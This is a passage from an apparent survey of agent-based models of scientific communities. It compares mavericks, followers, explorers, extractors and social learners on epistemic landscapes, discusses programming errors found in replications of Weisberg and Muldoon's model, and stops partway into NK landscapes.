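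After 200 steps, 100 agents had visited 81% of the significant patches in the flocking swarm and 86% in the repulsing one, compared with 37% for mavericks. Alexander and colleagues warn in a footnote that this comparison of epistemic progress is probably not meaningful, because mavericks, followers and controls stay at a summit once they find it, while swarm scientists keep walking and adding patches to their total. In the main text, they still rank the swarms above the mavericks on progress. The warning doesn't affect the comparison between mavericks and controls, because both stop at summits.

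Swarm agents also have an advantage the other types lack, because a flash of insight points them directly at the summit. The repaired controls are better evidence that a uniform community can search well, since they match the best swarm's speed without special information.

### A replication that kept one of the errors

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto judged the original model more favorably. Their FreePascal version reproduced the 2009 ranking, so they concluded that the computing mechanism was correct. But they had copied the follower rule from the original program, including its "at least as significant" test, and their followers got stuck between two patches just as the original followers had.

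They then tried two other follower rules. *G-followers* move to a visited patch only if it is more significant than their own, as in the published rule. This change of one symbol made followers about ten times more efficient. *N-followers* will also move to a patch that is equally significant, as in the original program, but they never return to a patch they have already visited themselves. N-followers were about 15 times more efficient than the original followers.

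Alexander and colleagues' figures are consistent with the tenfold gain for very small communities. Ten original followers visited 0.65% of the significant patches, while ten repaired followers visited about 7%. For 100 followers, the gain was only about threefold, from 7% to 23%.

The N-followers' success suggests that the original followers got stuck because they could not tell their own tracks from their colleagues', not because they accepted ties. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto see good reasons for a scientist to switch to an approach that is only as good as her current one. It might better suit her lab's equipment and expertise, or it might let her join forces with the people already using it. But a scientist who learns from others has no reason to return to an approach that has already failed for her.

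In their version, mavericks still outperformed G-followers, and mixed communities did better the more mavericks they had. This seems to contradict Alexander and colleagues, who found that controls did best. The results differ largely because the two teams corrected different rules.

| Version | Controls | Followers | Ranking by epistemic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weisberg and Muldoon | Delayed | Stuck in loops | Mavericks, controls, followers |
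| Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, with G-followers | Apparently still delayed | Repaired | Mavericks, followers, controls |
| Alexander and colleagues, 100 agents | Repaired | Repaired | Controls, mavericks, followers |

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto discuss the error in the follower rule but not the one in the control rule. They report that 400 of their controls made about as much progress as the originals in runs of every length, and the originals had reached only 24% after 500 cycles. Alexander and colleagues' repaired controls reached 89% in 500 steps with half as many agents. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto's replication therefore almost certainly kept the delay. Outsiders can't easily check, because the CoMSES catalog of agent-based models lists no public code for it.

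The controls also differed because agents in the FreePascal version have no heading and so don't walk in straight lines. Even without the delay, these controls would probably have searched the desert more slowly than Alexander and colleagues' controls did. If the original mavericks could see how good unvisited patches were, the mavericks in the replication probably could too.

The choice of repairs changes whether learning from colleagues looks better than working alone. In the original program, controls beat followers, so working alone looked better. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto point out that G-followers or N-followers would lead to the opposite conclusion. But they were comparing repaired followers with controls that apparently still stood idle most of the time. When Alexander and colleagues repaired both, the controls beat the followers again.

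Muldoon had recommended in 2007 that modelers rewrite simulations in another language to protect against software faults. This does not catch a mistake that the second team copies from the original program. To find one, someone has to compare the program with the published description or write a new program from the description alone.

### Which findings were artifacts

The followers' near-total failure was an artifact. Once their code is corrected, followers reach the summits about as fast as mavericks do. The mavericks' enormous lead over controls was also an artifact, and no version of the model without the delay has reproduced it. Whether mavericks have any lead over controls depends on which version of the maverick rule is used and on whether controls can move in straight lines.

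The errors also affected Weisberg and Muldoon's last experiment, in which a small share of mavericks tripled and then quadrupled the number of patches that 400 scientists visited. When Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto repeated it with G-followers, the number of patches visited no longer depended much on the number of mavericks, because followers that can move cover the desert without mavericks.

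With the programming errors corrected, mavericks still explore more of the hills than followers do. With 200 agents, Alexander and colleagues' mavericks visited 51% of the significant patches, compared with 29% for repaired followers. Avoiding what others have tried therefore helps a community cover more of the hills than seeking it out does, but it doesn't help the community find the summits faster.

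Adding mavericks to a community of followers still increases its progress, but this is weak support for cognitive diversity because the mavericks are better explorers than the followers. A uniform community can do much better than the mixture. In the experiment with separate totals, 100 followers and 50 mavericks together visited at most 40% of the significant patches in 1,000 steps, while 100 repaired controls visited 74% in 500 steps. Alexander and colleagues conclude that this model gives no reason to think diversity is useful in science, not that diversity is useless.

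Later work has mostly accepted the diagnosis. Pöyhönen (2016), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, agrees that some of the central results came from the errors in the control and follower rules. He adds that Weisberg and Muldoon published no robustness analysis, so readers could not tell which results depended on the model's main assumptions and which on incidental choices in the program. Aydinonat and colleagues distinguish the mismatch between rule and program from a mistake in analyzing the output. The mistake in analysis led to the claim about stimulation. Fixing the program would not have prevented that mistake, because the combined totals would still have risen when mavericks joined.

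The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's introduction to landscape models mentions the swarms and the alternative follower rules but not the errors. Weisberg and Muldoon do not appear to have published a reply, but they shared their code with both teams, and Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto thank them for answering questions about it.

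## Do explorers and extractors do better together?

In Thoma's model, explorers and extractors do better together as long as scientists can see and move a few patches beyond the adjacent ones. Thoma built the model because she thought Weisberg and Muldoon had represented followers implausibly. In their model, one visit reveals everything there is to learn from a patch, so a follower gains nothing by repeating a colleague's study instead of reading the results. Thoma's counterexample is the economist John Hicks, who followed Keynes's lead after reading the *General Theory* (1936) but did not repeat Keynes's work.

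Some of the duplication she complained of came from the coding error. She used figures from the faulty program to calculate that each follower found only about three new approaches in 500 rounds. (Alexander and colleagues diagnosed the fault in the same issue of *Philosophy of Science* that published her article.) But her objection also applies to the published rule, because a follower on a hill will choose a higher patch that someone has visited over an unvisited one.

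Thoma grants that repetition is useful in real science, because it catches errors and because the first person to try an approach may leave something for the next to find. A model could include these benefits, and later models let approaches run out gradually. Thoma kept the original assumption that repeating an approach adds nothing, and changed how the simulated scientists behave.

### Two ways to avoid duplication

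Both of Thoma's types look for patches nobody has visited. *Explorers* prefer to work far from everyone else, while *extractors* prefer to work close to somebody's success without copying it. Thoma illustrates this with a simplified history of economics, in which Keynes was the explorer and Hicks, Paul Samuelson and Alvin Hansen were extractors who supplied the formal models and policy advice that Keynes's book lacked.

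In each round, an explorer does the following:

1. If nobody else has visited any patch within its range, it climbs. It moves one patch straight ahead, unless its last step took it downhill, in which case it goes back and picks a new random direction.
2. If others have visited patches within its range, it moves to the unvisited patch that is farthest from the nearest of them.
3. If there are no unvisited patches within range, it moves to a random one.

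An extractor's rule has the same structure:

1. If nobody else has visited any patch within its range, it moves to a random unvisited one.
2. If others have, it finds the most significant patch they have visited and moves to the unvisited patch closest to it.
3. If there are no unvisited patches within range, it moves to a random one.

Suppose an agent can see only the eight patches around it. Colleagues have visited four of them: the northeast patch, with significance 0.2, the east and southwest patches, with 0.1 each, and the southeast patch, with 0. An explorer goes northwest, to the only unvisited patch that doesn't touch any of those four. An extractor goes north, to the unvisited patch next to the 0.2. Neither knows the significance of its new patch in advance.

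An agent's *range* is how far it can see and how far it can move in one round. At a range of 10, it can react to a colleague's result ten patches away and jump there immediately. Thoma interprets range as how well informed scientists are about work unlike their own and how easily they can switch to it.

She scores a community by the share of the map's total significance it has discovered, adding up the heights of all the patches visited. Unlike epistemic progress, this measure gives more credit for higher patches than for lower ones.

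### Results at short, medium and long range

Thoma used Weisberg and Muldoon's two-hill map and ran each combination 50 times. Most of the exact figures below come from an earlier draft, Thoma's *Explorers, Extractors, and the Benefits of Diversity in Science* (2013). The version the journal accepted in 2014 presents the main comparisons as graphs, and the few numbers in its text match the draft's. The table shows the average share of total significance that 40 agents discovered.

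| Range and time | All extractors | Mixture | All explorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local, 50 rounds | 1.4% | 8.3% (half explorers) | 14.9% |
| Local, 150 rounds | 29.7% | 59.7% (half explorers) | 67.4% |
| Range 10, 50 rounds | 24.9% | 42.3% (40% explorers) | 19.7% |
| Range 10, 150 rounds | 85.4% | 93.3% (40% explorers) | 58.4% |

With local movement, a community of only explorers does best until late in the search. The half-and-half mixture is slightly ahead after 300 rounds, at 91.3% to 89.9%, when little remains to be found. At a range of 10, the mixture is well ahead of both uniform communities from the start.

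Mixed communities started to do better than both uniform ones at a range of about 3. From there up to 10, the longest range Thoma tried short of the whole map, some mixture was ahead at every point she checked until almost nothing was left to find. The best mixtures mostly had between 20% and 50% explorers, but she warns against inferring an ideal proportion, because different mixtures performed similarly and results varied widely between runs.

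Mixing also made the outcome more predictable. After 150 rounds at a range of 10, the standard deviation was 12.5 percentage points for extractors alone and 3.1 for the mixture with 40% explorers. A community of only extractors often does nearly as well as a mixed one, but it is more likely to do badly.

If agents can see and move across the whole map, mixed communities still do best, but every kind of community is slower than when their range is 10. After 300 rounds, extractors alone had found 55.4% of the significance, and the best mixed community had found 78.7%.

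Thoma found the same pattern on maps with three or four hills. These landscapes are all easy to climb, so her result is hard to reconcile with Pöyhönen's finding that diversity helps only when the problem is difficult enough.

### Why range matters

In the draft, Thoma attributed the poor local results to the long, straight trails of visited patches that explorers leave behind. An extractor that seeks unvisited patches but can move only one patch at a time often can't cross these trails. In one typical run, explorers were the only ones to climb one of the hills. Thoma suspected that this was an artifact of the two-dimensional map, since real research has more dimensions and so more ways around a trail.

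By 2014 she had decided that fences "cannot be the whole story". At a range of 2, extractors can jump over a trail, but mixing still doesn't clearly help. Its benefits also keep growing at ranges where fences no longer matter. She ran simulations in which extractors could cross a trail whenever they seemed to be trapped, and mixing didn't help there either. Her revised explanation is that short-sighted extractors can't tell which trails lead somewhere good, so they depend on a successful explorer happening to pass right beside them. This fits the evidence better and is a more believable account of how real scientists might miss a colleague's breakthrough.

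At a range of 10, extractors notice when someone has landed on a hill. They gather near the summit and work outward, while explorers stay away from the crowd and search elsewhere. Thoma's figures suggest that explorers aren't especially good at finding significant patches, although she describes them as pointing the way. Forty agents that each visit a new patch every round will have covered 19.6% of the map after 50 rounds, 39.2% after 100 and 58.8% after 150. Communities of explorers had found 19.7%, 39.1% and 58.4% of the significance at those points, almost exactly what they would have found by choosing unvisited patches at random.

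This happens because an explorer climbs only when it can see nobody else's work. A circle of radius 10 contains over 300 patches, and with 40 agents on the map, every such circle soon includes a visited patch. Explorers therefore spend nearly all their time moving away from each other and hardly ever respond to significance. The mixture works because extractors make good use of an effectively random sample, so explorers don't need special insight into where the significant patches are.

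This also limits what we can conclude about cognitive diversity, because the mixture beat two uniform communities that both had poor strategies at this range. Explorers ignore what they find, and extractors have nobody to lead them to a hill. She did not try a community in which every scientist explores some of the time and extracts the rest, which might do just as well without two types of people. She does mention Rogier De Langhe's 2014 model, in which scientists switch between exploring new theories and exploiting existing ones according to the advantages and disadvantages of each. De Langhe argued that this flexibility is ideal.

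Thoma attributes the global results to extractors abandoning the lower hill. Once someone finds a patch higher than the lower summit, every extractor heads for the higher hill and circles outward from there. Agents with a range of 10 can't all do this, because those on the lower hill don't know about the higher one, and their limited knowledge helps the community cover both hills.

The explanation is plausible, but the global figures don't fit the rules as Thoma states them. If 40 agents each move to an unvisited patch in every round, they run out of patches after 256 rounds. Every community should have found everything by round 300, however its members chose where to go. Since none came close, many agents must have landed on patches that had already been visited, or on the same patch as each other. The draft does not discuss this, so the claim that global movement slows a community down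 is the least secure of Thoma's results.

### Is medium range realistic?

Thoma's answer depends on how long a round lasts. If a round lasts two months, Weisberg and Muldoon's 400 mavericks took about 33 years to find 90% of the significant patches, a plausible lifetime for a specialized field. Local movement would then mean that scientists know nothing about research they could be doing within four months. Hicks, for example, might have read an early paper by Keynes on his own topic without ever hearing of the *General Theory*. This ignorance would be easier to believe if each patch represented a broader approach, but then it would be hard to believe the model's assumption that one scientist can exhaust a patch in a single visit.

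Global movement, by contrast, requires too much of researchers. Nobody can follow everything in a large field, and changing methods is difficult. Keynes's followers, for example, kept many of the neoclassical tools they already knew.

This argument is more convincing about what scientists know than about what they can do. Reading about an unfamiliar method may take an afternoon, but learning to use it may take a year. In Thoma's model, an agent with a range of 10 that sees a success ten patches away can be working beside it in the next round. At one patch per round, the move would have taken 20 months. Thoma acknowledges that the range of sight and the range of movement could differ, and leaves this for future work. Until someone separates them, it is unclear whether mixtures benefit because extractors are well informed or because they can retrain almost instantly. Mixtures already do better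 at a range of 3, though by less, so her basic conclusion does not depend on a range as long as 10.

### Who would choose to be an explorer?

Explorers help the community in Thoma's model, but they discover less significance themselves than extractors do. At a range of 10, extractors discover more than four times as much per move as explorers in the same community. Explorers are ahead only briefly at the start, before there is much to extract. A scientist who cared only about making significant discoveries would therefore become an extractor, and if everyone did, the community would lose the benefits of having both.

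Thoma suggests that rewards for novelty might solve this problem. Funders often ask for original proposals, the European Research Council has made high-risk "frontier research" its main mission, and fame tends to go to people who thought of something new. On this view, the extra prestige compensates scientists for a search that usually finds less, and doesn't imply that novelty itself makes a result more significant. She compares this to the philosopher Michael Strevens's defense of the priority rule, which gives all the credit to the first person to make a discovery. However, her agents never choose their type, so although the model shows that explorers would need some compensation, it doesn't show that a novelty bonus would produce the right number of them.

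Heesen, in *The credit incentive to be a maverick*, doubts that it would. His model has no landscape. A scientist chooses a project's probability of success, p, and the impact it would have if it succeeded, c. These choices determine how quickly she can work, λ(p, c), because safer and more ambitious projects both take longer. If credit is proportional to impact, she earns credit at an expected rate of:

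C(p, c) = p · c · λ(p, c)

Heesen proves that, under fairly general assumptions about this trade-off, each scientist has exactly one best choice, which depends on what she is good at. There is no reason to expect a community's talents to occur in the proportions that would make it most productive. Prizes could reward high-impact work more generously, for example in proportion to c², but that makes everyone more ambitious, including those who were already taking large risks. In Heesen's example, a cautious scientist raises her target impact from 0.38 to 0.53 and a bolder one from 0.52 to 0.64. The community becomes more adventurous and, if anything, slightly less diverse.

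This is a serious problem for a bonus that rewards *impact*, but less of a problem for one that rewards distance from other people's work, which is what Thoma's explorers seek. A reward for distance shrinks as more people pursue it, unlike credit in Heesen's model, which doesn't depend on what anyone else is doing. This could limit the number of explorers even if all scientists had the same talents, though neither Thoma nor Heesen modeled such a reward.

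Without one, there is some reason to expect too little exploration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2016 model by Erich Kummerfeld and Kevin Zollman in which scientists explore as much as suits them individually, and so leave too much exploration to others. Real explorers may already receive some compensation, though. *Charting mobility patterns in the scientific knowledge landscape*, an analysis of researchers' publications, found no significant difference in citations or productivity between those it classed as explorers and those classed as exploiters. Citations measure credit as well as quality, so this result could mean explorers discover just as much or that their colleagues reward them for novelty.

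### Mixed communities in two other models

Devezer, Nardin and colleagues (2018), in *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework*, replaced the map with a set of 14 statistical models, one of which generates the data. The community always has a current favorite. In each step, a randomly chosen scientist proposes an alternative, compares it with the favorite on fresh data, and the winner becomes the new favorite. There are four types of scientist:

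- Theory testers propose a model that differs from the favorite by one variable.
- Boundary testers add interactions between variables to the favorite.
- Mavericks pick any of the 14 models at random.
- Replicators repeat the previous experiment with new data.

Devezer and colleagues compared communities in which 99% of the scientists were of one type with a community that had equal numbers of each type. In simulations with all four types, communities made up mostly of mavericks found the true model fastest. Those made up mostly of boundary testers were very slow, taking 1,592.5 steps on average, because boundary testers kept proposing models that were too complicated. The mixed community also found the true model quickly because it had enough mavericks.

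Devezer and colleagues conclude that diversity "optimizes" discovery, but the word is too strong. Their evidence is that the mixed community was never the worst on any of their measures and that its results varied little. It often wasn't the best. In the version without replicators, they used two standard methods for comparing models and measured how much of the time the true model was the community's favorite. The mixed community came third out of four with both methods. With one, the true model was the favorite 72% of the time among mavericks, 67% among theory testers, 62% in the mixed community and 48% among boundary testers. Boundary testers made up a third of the mixed community, and their poor strategy lowered its score.

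This agrees with Thoma on reliability, since mixing protected both communities from very bad outcomes. It doesn't support her stronger claim that a mixture beats every uniform community on average. The simulated scientists in Devezer and colleagues' study have no memory and influence each other only through the current favorite, so nobody can follow a maverick to a promising area and explore it thoroughly. Random guessing also works much better with 14 possibilities than with 10,201, and Devezer and colleagues expect real searches to involve far more than 14 models.

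They also found that the community doesn't need dedicated mavericks. When they gave every scientist a small chance of proposing something outside their usual strategy, theory testers and boundary testers discovered the truth much faster. Occasional exploration by everyone could therefore provide much of the benefit of a separate group of explorers, a possibility Thoma didn't test.

Ying, Venkatramanan and Chiu (2015), in *Modeling and Analysis of Scholar Mobility on Scientific Landscape*, again used a map with two hills, but added careers to the model. Each scholar collects part of the significance remaining on a patch, and what they have collected loses value over time. Scholars leave the field when they have no collected significance left or reach retirement age. *Experts* move to the most significant patch they can see, whether or not anyone has visited it. *Mavericks* look for unvisited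 patches, *followers* look for patches where others are working now, and *conservatives* look for patches that others have worked on at some point.

In communities of a single type, mavericks explored the most of the landscape. Experts collected the most significance when there were fewer than about 150 of them. Above that number, they crowded onto the same high patches and hindered each other. In a community with all four types, experts survived less well when everyone could see ten patches instead of one, again because they converged on the same places. Thoma's extractors had a similar problem when they could see the whole map. The other three types made better choices with a wider view, much as her extractors did at medium range.

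Ying and colleagues write that mavericks and experts both make essential contributions, which followers and conservatives build on. That sounds like Thoma's division of labor, but they did not compare how much significance mixed and uniform communities collected, so they have no evidence that the mixture does better.

In Ying and colleagues' model, mavericks were the type most sensitive to how fast achievements lose value. Few left early when decay was slow, but far more did when it was fast, and they then fared much worse than the other three types. Ying and colleagues compare slow decay to a research environment with enough posts and funding and no demand for publications every year. This kind of job security might keep explorers in science without a special reward for novelty, and a funder could provide it without judging whose work is novel.

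## What changes when exploring costs time and approaches run out?

In most of the models so far, trying a new approach takes no longer than returning to an old one, and a single visit yields everything the approach has to offer. Pöyhönen dropped both assumptions. He found that a delay before trying a new approach can end the mavericks' lead, and that when approaches run out gradually, the best kind of community depends on how hard the landscape is to climb and how quickly scientists use it up.

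### A delay for trying something new

Pöyhönen rebuilt Weisberg and Muldoon's model in Python and added a delay: an agent that enters a patch nobody has visited loses ten steps. After 200 steps, an even mix of mavericks and followers had reached higher patches, on average, than a community of only mavericks. With the control rule repaired, a mix of followers and controls did slightly better still. He concludes that when exploring takes longer than exploiting, plain hill climbing is a better strategy than hill climbing that avoids other people's approaches.

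Followers probably save most of their time on the hills, where they can walk up a trail of visited patches without stopping, while the maverick that made the trail had to wait at every patch. In the desert, under the published rule, they move onto unvisited patches and lose ten steps on each, just as mavericks do.

In Pöyhönen's model, a new patch takes about 11 times as long as an old one. Pöyhönen calls the extra time small, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his mavericks' strategy as "slightly more time-consuming", but both descriptions understate the difference. Weisberg assumed that a maverick needs ten times the resources of a follower, and mavericks without followers still did best in most of his scenarios. His results probably differ from Pöyhönen's partly because his followers still had the programming error and partly because he measured epistemic progress.

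Pöyhönen's experiment uses a different measure, the average significance of the patches where the agents are standing. A follower that joins a colleague on a summit adds nothing to epistemic progress, but it raises the average as much as if it had found the summit itself. The new measure therefore favors followers even without a delay. Pöyhönen doesn't report runs in which he changed only the measure or only the delay. The early cutoff also works against mavericks. In Alexander and colleagues' simulations, 100 mavericks needed 54 steps to find both summits. With a ten-step wait at each new patch, the same search would take nearly 600. The experiment is good evidence that the mavericks' superiority is fragile, but it doesn't show how long exploration has to take before a mixture does better.

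### Counting work instead of peaks

Pöyhönen changed the measure because he thinks both of Weisberg and Muldoon's main scores can reward failure. Suppose every synthetic biologist switches to the same kind of computational modeling because it currently yields the most. The community has found the peak, so it gets the maximum score for speed. But nobody is making new molecules, and the modeling will soon run out of new results. He interprets a landscape's peak as the most productive way to advance the topic, not as the solution to a problem, so in his view a community gains little by putting everyone there.

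Epistemic progress is higher when scientists spread out, but it counts a low patch the same as a summit. Pöyhönen thinks this makes the measure misleading on maps with many dead ends (low local peaks), such as a badly formulated research question that no small change can fix. Aydinonat and colleagues, who include Pöyhönen under his later name, Reijula, point out that the problem is in the concept itself, so even a program with no errors would have it.

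His replacement is *epistemic work*, the significance that scientists collect over time. In each step, an agent collects a fixed fraction, λ, of the significance of its patch:

w = λ(s₀ + s₁ + … + sₜ)

Here s₀, s₁ and so on are the heights of the patches the agent occupied at each step up to time t. The community's work is the sum of w over all agents.

By itself, this measure would also reward everyone for crowding onto the summit, so Pöyhönen added *depletion*, which removes from a patch whatever an agent collects there. If λ is 0.01, a patch of height 1,000 yields 10 in the first step, which lowers it to 990, and 9.9 in the second. After 69 steps, half of its significance is gone, and a newcomer would collect only about 5 in its first step. After about 460 steps, only 1% is left.

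Depletion also makes the model's picture of visiting a patch more believable. Scientists make progress by spending time on a good approach, and a second scientist can usefully join the first until little is left to find. The parameter λ measures how quickly an approach produces its results relative to how quickly scientists can change approach. A small λ describes a field in which switching is quick but getting results is slow.

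### When is a colleague's approach worth adopting?

Pöyhönen named his version the *broadcasting model* because agents can see how well all their colleagues are doing, wherever they are on the map. This represents learning from publications and conferences. He considers it realistic because one landscape covers such a narrow topic that the researchers working on it should know each other's work. But unlike Thoma's agents, who can jump to a distant patch, his have to walk there.

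Every agent follows the same procedure:

1. If its patch is at least as significant as the one it was on in the previous step, it keeps going in the same direction.
2. If not, it works out which colleague's approach offers the largest gain per step of travel. If that gain is above the agent's threshold, it heads for that colleague.
3. If no colleague offers enough, it moves towards a higher neighboring patch, choosing at random if there are several. If there are none, it stops.

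Agents differ only in their threshold, α. An agent adopts a colleague's approach if

α < Δs / Δt

where Δs is the difference in significance between the two approaches and Δt is the number of steps it would take to get there. The threshold represents how much the agent expects to gain per step by searching alone.

For example, suppose a scientist's approach has a significance of 200. One colleague's approach has a significance of 800 but is 30 steps away, so adopting it would gain her 600 ÷ 30 = 20 per step. Another's has a significance of 500 and is only 5 steps away, a gain of 300 ÷ 5 = 60 per step. With a threshold of 50, she would join the second colleague, even though the first has the better approach. If the second colleague weren't there, she would search alone, but with a threshold of 1 she would join the first. With a threshold of 100, she would ignore both.

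Pöyhönen calls agents with thresholds around 1 *social learners* and those with thresholds around 100 *individual learners*. A social learner will cross the longest distance on the map for a gain of about 71. An individual learner in the desert will follow a colleague on a summit of height 1,000 only if the colleague is less than 10 steps away. Individual learners resemble Weisberg and Muldoon's controls, because they mostly ignore other people's work and don't try to avoid it. But he calls them mavericks in his conclusion, which makes his result sound more like Weisberg and Muldoon's than it is.

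Social learning gives an agent a reason to go downhill. If its first steps towards a colleague's approach take it onto lower ground, it compares approaches again. The colleague's approach now offers a larger gain and is closer, so the agent normally keeps going.

Under the published procedure, an agent in a completely flat desert would never consult its colleagues. Every patch there has a value of zero, no lower than the last one, so the agent would never get past the first instruction. But Pöyhönen describes social learners flocking to a hill as soon as one of them finds it. Perhaps the hills on his map have faint slopes that extend into the desert, or perhaps the program differs from the description.

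### Smooth and rugged landscapes

Pöyhönen placed 50 agents on a 101-by-101 map and compared a community of individual learners, a community of social learners and a diverse community whose thresholds were spread evenly between 1 and 100. He first used two smooth hills, then added 200 small bumps to create dead ends. The table shows the share of the map's significance that each community collected in 400 steps.

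| Landscape | Depletion rate (λ) | Individual learners | Social learners | Diverse community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 0.001 | 0.071 | 0.070 | 0.073 |
| Smooth | 0.01 | 0.405 | 0.401 | 0.411 |
| Smooth | 0.1 | 0.934 | 0.897 | 0.939 |
| Rugged | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.038 | 0.021 |
| Rugged | 0.01 | 0.074 | 0.146 | 0.128 |
| Rugged | 0.1 | 0.411 | 0.340 | 0.445 |

On the smooth map, the three communities collected almost the same amount in different ways. Individual learners spread out and worked on both hills at the same time. Social learners flocked to whichever hill one of them had found, used it up, and then had to search for the other. The diverse community was always slightly ahead, but by too little to matter.

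On the rugged map, at a depletion rate of 0.01, social learners collected twice as much as individual learners. Individual learners climbed the nearest bump and got stuck there, but social learners left their bumps to join successful colleagues. At the slowest depletion rate, social learners collected four times as much as individual learners. At the fastest rate, however, social learners did worst and the diverse community did best.

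According to Pöyhönen, the reversal happens because a few agents who happen to find the hills can exhaust them without help when approaches run out quickly. Fast depletion probably also contributes by freeing agents from dead ends. At a depletion rate of 0.1, a single agent removes 99% of a patch's significance in 44 steps, so it soon wears down a small bump and moves on. At 0.01, removing that much takes longer than the whole 400-step run.

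Depletion also makes information about colleagues' success go out of date. In the earlier example, the scientist with a threshold of 1 set off for an approach worth 800 that was 30 steps away. If her colleague kept working there, the approach would still be worth 592 when she arrived at a depletion rate of 0.01, but only 34 at a rate of 0.1. The colleague would probably have moved to a fresh patch nearby by then, so the trip might still be useful, but much less than she expected. The adoption rule ignores this loss. Pöyhönen also tried agents that take depletion into account, and in his initial experiments they didn't change the overall pattern.

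### A minority that ignores the crowd

Social learners do well on most rugged landscapes, but they are prone to *herding*, which means copying others when their own information would serve them better. The whole community often ends up on one hill. Once they have used it up, nobody knows where the other hill is, and the bumps make it hard to find. Many of these communities never found the second hill in 1,000 steps.

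Pöyhönen tried to solve this problem by replacing 10 of the 50 social learners with individual learners. On a map with 100 bumps and a depletion rate of 0.01, the mixed community did clearly better than a community of only one type, especially after about 500 steps. By then the first hill was running out, and at least one individual learner was probably still working on the hill that everyone else had neglected. The social learners could see that learner's results and move to the same hill.

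Communities with 10% to 20% individual learners collected the most, and they found both hills more reliably than social learners alone. With more than 20%, too many agents got stuck on bumps. The communities ranked in the same order at every level of ruggedness he examined, although on the bumpiest maps a few extra individual learners could help slightly towards the end. Individual learners also made the search more thorough, because they left an area only after using up all its patches.

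This seems to conflict with the table, where the diverse community did worse than social learners at the same depletion rate. But that community had a different mix of agents, with about half above a threshold of 50, and the table stops at 400 steps, before the first hill has run out. Independent scientists help the others most when the others need somewhere new to search. The later experiment therefore supports having a small independent minority in a long search, but it doesn't show that every kind of diversity helps.

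Pöyhönen's result is better evidence for cognitive diversity than Weisberg and Muldoon's, because the mixture did better than two uniform communities of the same size. But those two communities were at opposite extremes. Pöyhönen's main comparisons on rugged landscapes don't include a community in which everyone has the same moderate threshold, or one in which everyone works independently some of the time. Occasional exploration by everyone might provide much of the same benefit, as it did in Devezer and colleagues' model.

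### How hard does the problem have to be?

Pöyhönen's results suggest that social learning and diversity are worthwhile only if the problem is hard enough. On a smooth landscape, anyone who keeps climbing will do well. On a moderately rugged one, social learning gets scientists out of dead ends, and a few independent colleagues protect them from herding. But as the number of bumps increases further, every community does badly and success is mostly luck.

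Even on a rugged landscape, the best community depends on how quickly approaches run out. Pöyhönen concentrates on a depletion rate of 0.01 because coordination is important there: 50 agents can use up both hills in 1,000 steps only if they work together well. He considers faster rates less interesting because a handful of agents can use up the hills. This is a reasonable choice for studying coordination, but it means he looks most closely at conditions in which diversity is likely to matter. He presents the model as an account of how diversity could help, and says that the data needed to calibrate it, such as how difficult real problems are, isn't readily available.

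The benefit of diversity also depends on how well individuals search, which may explain why Thoma found large benefits on smooth landscapes and Pöyhönen found almost none. Thoma's explorers and extractors each make up for a weakness in the other type. Pöyhönen's agents can all find and climb a smooth hill by themselves, so they have less to gain from each other.

People may be better at searching alone than any of these agents. In *Collective incentives reduce over-exploitation of social information in unconstrained human groups*, heavy use of other people's discoveries had drawbacks for the group, although some simulations suggest otherwise. The proposed explanation is that simulated individuals typically wander at random, while people remember where they have been and search systematically. Independent search consistently helped groups when rewards were spread out, but when rewards were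 concentrated, groups had to balance searching separately with exploiting a find together.

Individual learners in the broadcasting model can't remember a promising area or plan a route around a dip, though they don't move at random. If real researchers can do these things, the model probably exaggerates how much they need to learn from each other. Each agent's threshold also never changes. People seem more flexible. In *Adaptive mechanisms of social and asocial learning in immersive collective foraging*, participants' own performance drove both how they searched alone and how they learned from others.

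### Who pays for exploration?

Pöyhönen measured what a whole community collects, but the speed of depletion also affects which scientists do well. Ying and colleagues used a model in which patches run out in the same way, and compared depletion rates of 5% and 50% in a community of 200 scholars with equal numbers of their four types. The change affected mavericks the most. When patches run out quickly, scientists who arrive early have a large advantage, and mavericks are more likely than the other types to do so. Scientists in a fast-depleting field might therefore explore for their own benefit, without the special rewards that Thoma thought explorers needed.

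That advantage depends on other people recognizing the value of what explorers find. *Science Utopia?* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a research system in which others may overlook that value. Large language models play the researchers, who choose topics, submit papers, review each other's work and apply for grants. Each year uses up part of a researcher's budget, and those who run out of money leave. To keep the science realistic, the simulated researchers submit real papers that match their chosen topics.

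Jin and colleagues compared three strategies over ten years. Explorers move to topics far from their own previous work, cautious explorers move to nearby topics, and exploiters continue with what they know. (Thoma's explorers keep away from *other people's* work.) All three groups started with equal funding and reputation. Reviewers accepted 29.8% of explorers' papers, 37.2% of cautious explorers' and 39.2% of exploiters'. At first, explorers were more likely than the others to remain active, but by the tenth year only 41.1% of them were still active, compared with about 53% of the other two groups.

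Communities made up mostly of explorers covered a wider range of topics at first, but as explorers left, their research became less varied than that of communities made up mostly of cautious explorers. The average difference over the ten years was small, at 0.156 on a cumulative scale from 0 to 9. Cautious explorers had a clearer advantage over exploiters, ending with 8.5 more active research topics.

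In this simulation, much of the disadvantage of exploring comes from reviewers and funders, whereas in Pöyhönen's experiment it comes from the extra time the research takes. The size of the disadvantage in the simulation therefore depends on how language models judge papers and proposals, and human reviewers might be more or less generous to newcomers. But the way it builds up is plausible, because several years of lower acceptance rates and smaller grants may force a scientist to leave, even if one rejected paper would not. Jin and colleagues conclude that policies to encourage exploration should also help exploratory researchers stay in science.

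## When does adopting other people's results help on a problem with interacting parts?

When the parts of an approach interact, borrowing from a colleague is safest if the borrowed part works independently of the rest, or if the borrower copies the whole approach. Even then, a community can end up worse off if everyone copies the best approach as soon as it appears. The models in this section use NK landscapes, which are rugged because the value of one choice depends on others, whereas Pöyhönen made his map rugged by scattering small bumps over it.

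### How an NK landscape works

Stuart Kauffman and other theoretical biologists developed NK landscapes in the 1980s to study how genes combine to produce fitness. In NK models of research, an approach is a list of N yes-or-no choices, written as a string of 0s and 1s. Three choices give eight possible approaches, from 000 to 111, and 20 choices give over a million. Two approaches are neighbors if they differ in a single choice.

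Each choice contributes a value between 0 and 1. That value depends on the choice itself and on K of the other choices. The score of the approach is the average:

score = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) ÷ N

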